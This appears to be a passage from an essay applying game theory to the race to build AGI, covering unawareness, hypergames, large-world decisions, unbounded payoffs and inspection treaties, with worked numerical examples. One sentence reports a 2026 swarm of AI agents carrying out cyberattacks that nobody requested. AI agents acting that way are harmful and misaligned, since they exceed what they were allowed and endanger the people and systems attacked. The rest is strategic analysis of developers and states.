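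Finally, participants saw their exact risk in every round, whereas nobody knows how dangerous the next AI system will be. Experiments on climate change suggest that this difference matters a great deal. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups that knew exactly where a dangerous threshold lay were almost certain to cooperate to avoid it, even when they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that uncertainty about the threshold's location reduced contributions and made catastrophe more likely. An early warning that located the threshold to within 10 per cent brought contributions almost back to the level under certainty, but one that located it only to within 30 per cent had little effect. If developers react similarly, tests that show only roughly where AI becomes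 dangerous may not be enough to make them slow down together.

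## Races whose moves, players and stakes are not known in advance

People who play a race game for money know which actions they have, who their rival is and what the prize is worth. Developers of AGI are sure of none of these. That is the basis of a general objection to applying equilibrium analysis to the race:

1. The definition of an equilibrium refers to a stated game, with a complete list of players, actions and payoffs.
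2. The race to AGI keeps producing actions, players and payoffs that were on nobody's list.
3. There is therefore no fixed game whose equilibrium anyone could prove.

As early as 1972, the economist George Shackle objected that game theory assumes players know every possibility and so leaves out surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war" (quoted in Schipper 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*).

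The definition of a Nash equilibrium requires a list of each player's possible actions, because it compares the player's payoff with what it would get from every alternative. But an incomplete list may not matter much, because a new action upsets an equilibrium only if some player would gain by switching to it. An equilibrium proved from the old list may therefore still hold, though nobody can tell until they know what the new action is.

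The race does produce new moves. During 2026 a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. A game written a year earlier would probably have included none of these. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a more drastic move, a strike on a rival's data centres, but points out that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and that eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible. The goal of the race can also change. *Against racing to AGI* counts any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage as a plausible target, so a race could start long before AGI is close.

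The leading companies and their supply of chips are mostly known six months ahead, so a list of players and moves could be nearly complete for that period, but not for ten years. New moves can also make a race less dangerous. In the early nuclear age some strategists, von Neumann among them, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal. Missiles hidden in submarines later let each side retaliate after any attack, which removed the advantage of striking first.

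Proofs about the race may still be possible even if its moves, players and stakes keep changing, because a proof can cover a game in which players discover moves as they go, or a whole class of games at once.

### Players who have not thought of a move

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A company that does not know whether its rival has a secret data centre can still assign that possibility a probability, unless the possibility has never occurred to it.

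*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts from a small game with abstract moves, which might describe two states, A and B. A can settle for a modest agreement worth 1 to each, or propose a stricter one with inspections. If B accepts inspections, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If B refuses them, A gets 0 and B gets 2. When both states understand the game, A proposes the stricter agreement and B accepts. But if A has never considered that B could accept inspections, it expects 0 from proposing and settles for 1, even though the better equilibrium still exists.

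A can make the same mistake even when both states know every move. Suppose A assigns probability *p* to the possibility that B has never thought of accepting inspections. Proposing the stricter agreement is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, so A settles for the modest one if *p* is above one half, even if B was ready to accept.

To handle such cases, Halpern and Rêgo describe a situation by a collection of games. One is the true game, and the others are games that some player might believe it is playing. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each player has a separate strategy for every game it might believe it is playing, and each strategy is a best response within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. To do so, they treat a player as a different player for each game it might believe it is playing, then join all the games into one that opens with a chance move selecting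 among them. The result is a standard game, which has a Nash equilibrium.

So players do not need to agree on the game for an equilibrium to exist. But the proof assumes what Halpern and Rêgo call an omniscient modeller, who knows every move in the true game, including those the players have not thought of, and nobody has that knowledge of the race to AGI.

They also let a player suspect that there is a move it has not thought of. The player adds a "virtual move" to its model of the game and guesses what would follow, much as a chess program searches a few moves ahead and then scores the position. Suppose a developer expects a payoff of 5 from racing and 3 from pacing, but thinks that racing might provoke a response it cannot imagine. If it scores that response at −15, it should race only if the probability of the response is below 10 per cent. If it scores it at −95, the limit is 2 per cent.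 The method is coherent, but the answer depends on the response's probability and score, and the developer has almost no evidence for either.

### A discovery that ends an equilibrium

In Halpern and Rêgo's equilibrium, a player may be surprised. Schipper argues that it is therefore not an equilibrium, because an equilibrium should be able to last. The following example has the same structure as Schipper's, but replaces the employer and employee with two AI developers, A and B. Each year A decides whether to share its safety research with B.

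| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its research | 2 | 2 |
| A shares, B ignores it | 3 | 1 |
| A shares, B uses it to make its systems safer | 4 | 4 |
| A shares, B uses it to develop faster | 0 | 6 |

It has not occurred to A that safety research could speed up development, so A knows only the first three rows. Sharing its research looks better to A whatever B does, so A shares it. B knows all four rows and uses the research to develop faster. Each has made its best choice in the game it believes it is playing, so this is an equilibrium by the definitions theorists had proposed for such games. It lasts only one year, because A has then seen the fourth row and keeps its research to itself from the second year on.

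Schipper calls such a game *self-destroying*, because playing it rationally changes how the players understand the game. A theory of learning alone cannot describe what happened to A, because ordinary learning removes possibilities and discovery adds them.

Schipper then follows the players from one game to the next until rational play reveals nothing new. This last game is called *self-confirming*, and in it the players can reach a *self-confirming equilibrium*, where each does its best given its beliefs and never sees anything that contradicts them. Schipper proves that every finite game with unawareness leads to a self-confirming game. Players never forget a move they have discovered, so they cannot return to an earlier game, and because there are finitely many games, the discoveries must stop.

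The players may stop discovering new moves too early. Suppose A could reward B for using the research safely by giving it early access to A's next model, and that each would then get 7. B has never thought of this reward, so it expects only 4 from using the research safely. It develops faster instead, A stops sharing, and they never reach the point at which A would have made the offer. Both get 2 every year from then on. As Schipper remarks of a similar example, A has every reason to tell B about the reward but no way to do so within the game. Companies could avoid this by talking to each other, though they might keep quiet for fear of revealing their plans.

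The theorem is a good answer to Shackle because it shows that game theory can represent surprise, but it is less useful for predicting the race to AGI. All the discoveries come from one finite list of moves the analyst wrote down beforehand, and the set of players never changes. Players also learn their own payoff as soon as a round ends. Schipper concedes that this can be implausible, citing Wilhelm Röntgen, who did not immediately realise that the X-rays he discovered were harmful. A company that discovers a new capability may likewise not know for years whether the discovery was beneficial or disastrous.

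### When each side is playing a different game

In the 1970s Peter Bennett proposed the *hypergame*, in which each player has its own version of the conflict. The versions may differ in who the players are, what they can do or what they want. In a *first-level* hypergame, nobody realises that the versions differ (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025, *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*). In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one player knows that another may see the conflict differently. A *hypergame Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version.

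Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, used the idea to ask why two sides that genuinely fear each other find it so hard to stop arming. Two AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose each has the preferences of a stag hunt but believes its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever happens. Each therefore races and sees the other race. Joint racing is the only equilibrium of this hypergame, even though joint pacing is an equilibrium of the true game.

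The developers will not discover the mistake by continuing to race. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) explains that an equilibrium based on misperceptions can be stable because each player does what the others expect, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. To end the equilibrium, one developer would have to do something its rival thought it would never do. If A paced alone for a while, it would do worse than by racing, but B could no longer believe that A always prefers to race. This argument for a temporary unilateral pause does not depend on the rival being persuaded by the danger.

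A player may also choose an action that is missing from its rival's version of the game, and Bennett called the result *strategic surprise*. The standard example is the fall of France in 1940, when German armour attacked through the Ardennes, a route that French commanders had discounted. That outcome is not a hypergame Nash equilibrium, because it does not appear in the French version of the game.

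Players can also do badly because they misjudge what others know. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob both know all of their possible actions, and the only equilibrium of the game gives each of them 2. But Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about one of her actions. If he didn't, he would aim for an outcome worth 3 to each, and she could use the secret action to get 4. Bob does know about it, and also knows that Alice thinks he doesn't, so he prepares for it, and she ends up with 0 and he with 1. Two companies could both end up worse off in this way if one had a secret capability that the other had discovered without its knowledge.

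Such mistakes can also help. In another of Feinberg's examples, two players face the same prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. Since both know which round is the last, the usual theory predicts that they will defect throughout and finish with 0 each. But if each believes the other has never thought of defecting, each will wait until the last round to defect, because doing so earlier would reveal the idea and end cooperation. Each expects a total of 21, but both defect in the last round, to their surprise, and finish with 18 each. Feinberg (2004), in *Subjective Reasoning*, had already shown that slight uncertainty about what others are aware of can be enough to produce cooperation in such games. Two developers could pace for years on this basis, but a single report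 of cheating elsewhere would end the cooperation.

Hypergames are better at explaining a conflict afterwards than at predicting one. Bennett's approach began as a way to analyse past conflicts, and *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) automates part of the work with a procedure that searches for beliefs under which a seemingly irrational outcome makes sense. But if an analyst is free to choose what each side believed, some set of beliefs will fit almost any outcome. A hypergame of the AGI race would be informative only if the analyst had evidence of those beliefs beforehand, such as intelligence assessments or interviews with officials.

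### Small worlds and large worlds

When players estimate the chances for themselves, equilibrium analysis assumes that they follow *Bayesian decision theory*, which means they give every possibility a probability, revise the probabilities as evidence comes in and choose whatever has the best average payoff. Leonard Savage, who set out the theory in 1954, thought it valid only in what he called a small world. Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

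The restriction follows from Savage's axioms, which require a player's choices to be consistent with one another, including the choices it would make after any piece of news. A player can check this consistency only if it can imagine the news. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore therefore considers the theory unsuitable for the large worlds of scientific discovery and whole economies, and a race to AGI involves both.

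*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares two design problems. A manufacturer of tin cans can calculate which shape uses the least metal, but an aircraft company designing a flight control system cannot foresee every condition in which the aircraft will fly. The paper argues that in the second kind of problem, a best response may not exist. If none exists, there is no equilibrium, since an equilibrium consists of best responses. Aircraft companies still build control systems that work, by looking for designs that perform acceptably in many conditions, including some worse than any they expect. A developer or a government could choose its policy in the same way.

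Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, give this approach a more formal basis. They show that in standard models of awareness, players cannot believe they are unaware of something. But people have been surprised before and have seen others overlook things, so they can infer by induction that they are overlooking things too. Grant and Quiggin suggest that players should then follow rules of thumb that exclude actions likely to have unforeseen consequences, and connect this with the precautionary principle in environmental regulation.

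The induction alone does not show that such a rule favours pacing in AGI development, though the rule seems to. A pause can also have unforeseen consequences, such as a breakthrough by a less careful rival, and some surprises are welcome. The rule supports caution if the bad surprises from racing would be larger or harder to reverse than those from pausing. That is plausible if a developer can end its pause at any time, but less plausible if the pause might let a rival win permanently.

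### A race that happens only once

Theorems about learning already weaken the argument that players will reach an equilibrium with practice. If the race to AGI happens only once, the argument does not apply at all, because players cannot practise by repeating it.

Parts of the race repeat. Companies release several models a year and can learn how quickly their rivals respond, but they learn much less about the risk of catastrophe. If each release carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would be an 82 per cent chance of twenty releases passing safely, so twenty safe releases would hardly distinguish this risk from none. If the danger begins only above some level of capability, releases below that level provide no evidence about the danger.

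In *The Learning Approach to Games*, İşeri and Bayraktar (2026) propose studying the players themselves rather than equilibria. They point out that someone who plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random is unlikely to win a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten opponents, because the winner will be a player who predicts the others and misleads them. They also cite experiments in which Nash equilibrium describes human behaviour badly even in simple games. Their tournament example depends on opponents having habits to exploit. If everyone else chose at random, no strategy would improve a player's chances, so random play would still be an equilibrium. Predicting real opponents requires observing them, and a race that happens once provides few observations of the stage that matters most. İşeri and Bayraktar accept that the traditional approach remains appropriate for designing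 policies in well-defined environments.

In a race that happens only once, players can rely only on reasoning. A strategy is *rationalisable* if it is a best response to something the others might rationally do, given what they might rationally expect, and so on. Schipper recalls that he and two colleagues once rejected equilibrium for games with unawareness and used rationalisability instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant, so only racing is rationalisable and the prediction is the same as before. In the stag hunt, both actions are rationalisable, so we can no longer predict that the players will choose the same one. A can pace because it expects B to pace, while B races because it expects A to race. Neither has reasoned badly, even though the outcome is not an equilibrium.

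### Payoffs that nobody can state

A company that measures success in profit has no obvious payoff for a world in which AGI has made money unimportant. A player that is unsure whether an outcome is worth 5 or 50 can average the two, but a player that cannot compare the outcome with others has no values to average. Games with unawareness do not solve this problem. Schipper takes the payoffs of imagined moves as given and offers no theory of where they come from. The problem is worse if values change during the race, because it is then unclear which ranking of outcomes to use.

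If payoffs have no upper limit, a developer may be unable to choose between moves by comparing their average payoffs. Suppose a developer thinks that AGI is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. If racing gives the developer a 60 per cent chance of winning and pacing gives it 10 per cent, both have an infinite average payoff, so comparing averages cannot show which is better. If catastrophe is also infinitely bad, the averages are undefined.

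The usual remedy is to cap the payoffs, but the result may then depend on the cap. AGI is worth 11 on average with a cap of 1,024, and 21 with a cap of about a million. Racing adds 50 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, which is worth 5.5 with the lower cap and 10.5 with the higher one. If the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by 8, the developer should pace with the lower cap and race with the higher one, and no observation of the race could show which cap is right. Results that depend only on the order of the payoffs, such as the dominance of racing in a prisoner's dilemma, avoid this problem, but few models with a risk of catastrophe are of that kind.

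### Players who can rewrite the rules

Treaties, laws and binding commitments change the game while the players are in it, but a modeller can include them as moves in a larger game. Suppose two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both pace themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Before they choose, they can sign a treaty that fines a state 3 if inspectors catch it racing. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors catch a state that races.

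| Chance of detection | Equilibria under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Both race |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Both pace, or both race |
| Above 2/3 | Both pace |

The theorem that racing is the only equilibrium still holds for the original game, but reliable inspections let the states change the game by signing a treaty. Signing is then an equilibrium, and so is refusing to sign, because a treaty with only one signature has no effect.

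Whether the treaty stops the race depends on *d*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AGI development is far harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it happens inside commercial clouds. If that keeps *d* below a third, both states will still race and pay the fines. Others think that outsiders can verify limits on frontier AI, and better inspection technology could raise *d* above a third within a few years.

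The larger game also has rules, such as who may propose a treaty and who collects the fines, and players might change those too. A modeller can add another level to cover each such change, but every level needs a list of possible rules, and people invent rules that are not on the list. The objection about missing moves therefore applies to treaties as much as to technology.

### What a model can still establish

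A modest defence of equilibrium analysis is that its theorems are conditional. They describe what follows if the players, moves and payoffs are as stated, so a new move in the real race cannot make them false. This makes them useful for testing arguments. For example, anyone who claims that developers must race because each wants to win must explain why their situation differs from the stag hunt, where each player wants to do well and joint pacing is an equilibrium. But a theorem supports a forecast only if its conditions hold. Modellers choose those conditions, and different choices have led to proofs that additional competitors make a race more dangerous and proofs that they make it safer.

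A stronger defence relies on results about the direction of change, which may hold even if the details are wrong. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a general result of this kind in 1990, for games in which each player gains more from an action the more others take it. The earlier example of five developers is such a game. Joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria, and a developer that races alone is 2 worse off. A subsidy of 2.5 for racing removes joint pacing, but no subsidy for racing can remove joint racing. An analyst needs only the sign of the effects to know this. The result would fail if a discovery changed the game so that a developer gained less from racing when others race, as in chicken.

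Agreement between different models is also some evidence that a result will hold in an unfamiliar race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams, Roussel and colleagues' race between states, Gan's race between labs and the model of the suicide region, racing becomes less attractive when the gap between winning and losing shrinks. The reason is much the same in each model. A smaller gap makes a lead worth less, whatever the lead consists of. This result would probably hold for many new technologies. It is less certain that greater danger makes developers more careful. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's race, but in the suicide region a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone.

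Bounds that hold across all equilibria, like Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling on the risk of disaster, apply whichever equilibrium the players choose, but they can fail when a player discovers a new move. Such bounds often start from the payoff a player can guarantee itself, such as the 2 a developer can secure by racing in the prisoner's dilemma. If the developer discovers a new move, the guarantee still holds because the developer can ignore it. But if its rival discovers a form of sabotage that leaves the developer with 1 if it races and 0 if it paces, the guarantee falls to 1, and outcomes that the old bound excluded become possible.

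Finally, a modeller can treat each new stage of the race as a new state and assign a probability to every form it might take. Suppose racing gains a developer 1 this year, and the next stage will take one of two forms with equal probability. In one, a lead is worth another 5, and in the other it is worth nothing. Racing is then better than pacing by 3.5 on average. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a third form, in which having raced reduces the developer's payoff by 20, and the other two remain equally likely, pacing is better by 1. The calculation is easy once all three forms are listed, but an analyst who had thought of only the first two would have given a valid proof, from an incomplete model, that racing is better.

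The analyst can make a list of stages complete by describing their effects instead of their causes. After any breakthrough, the leader either can or cannot stop its rival from catching up, and the developers either can or cannot control their systems. These four cases cover every breakthrough, including technologies nobody has imagined. The analyst still has to give each case a probability and a payoff, and each number is an average over events nobody can describe.
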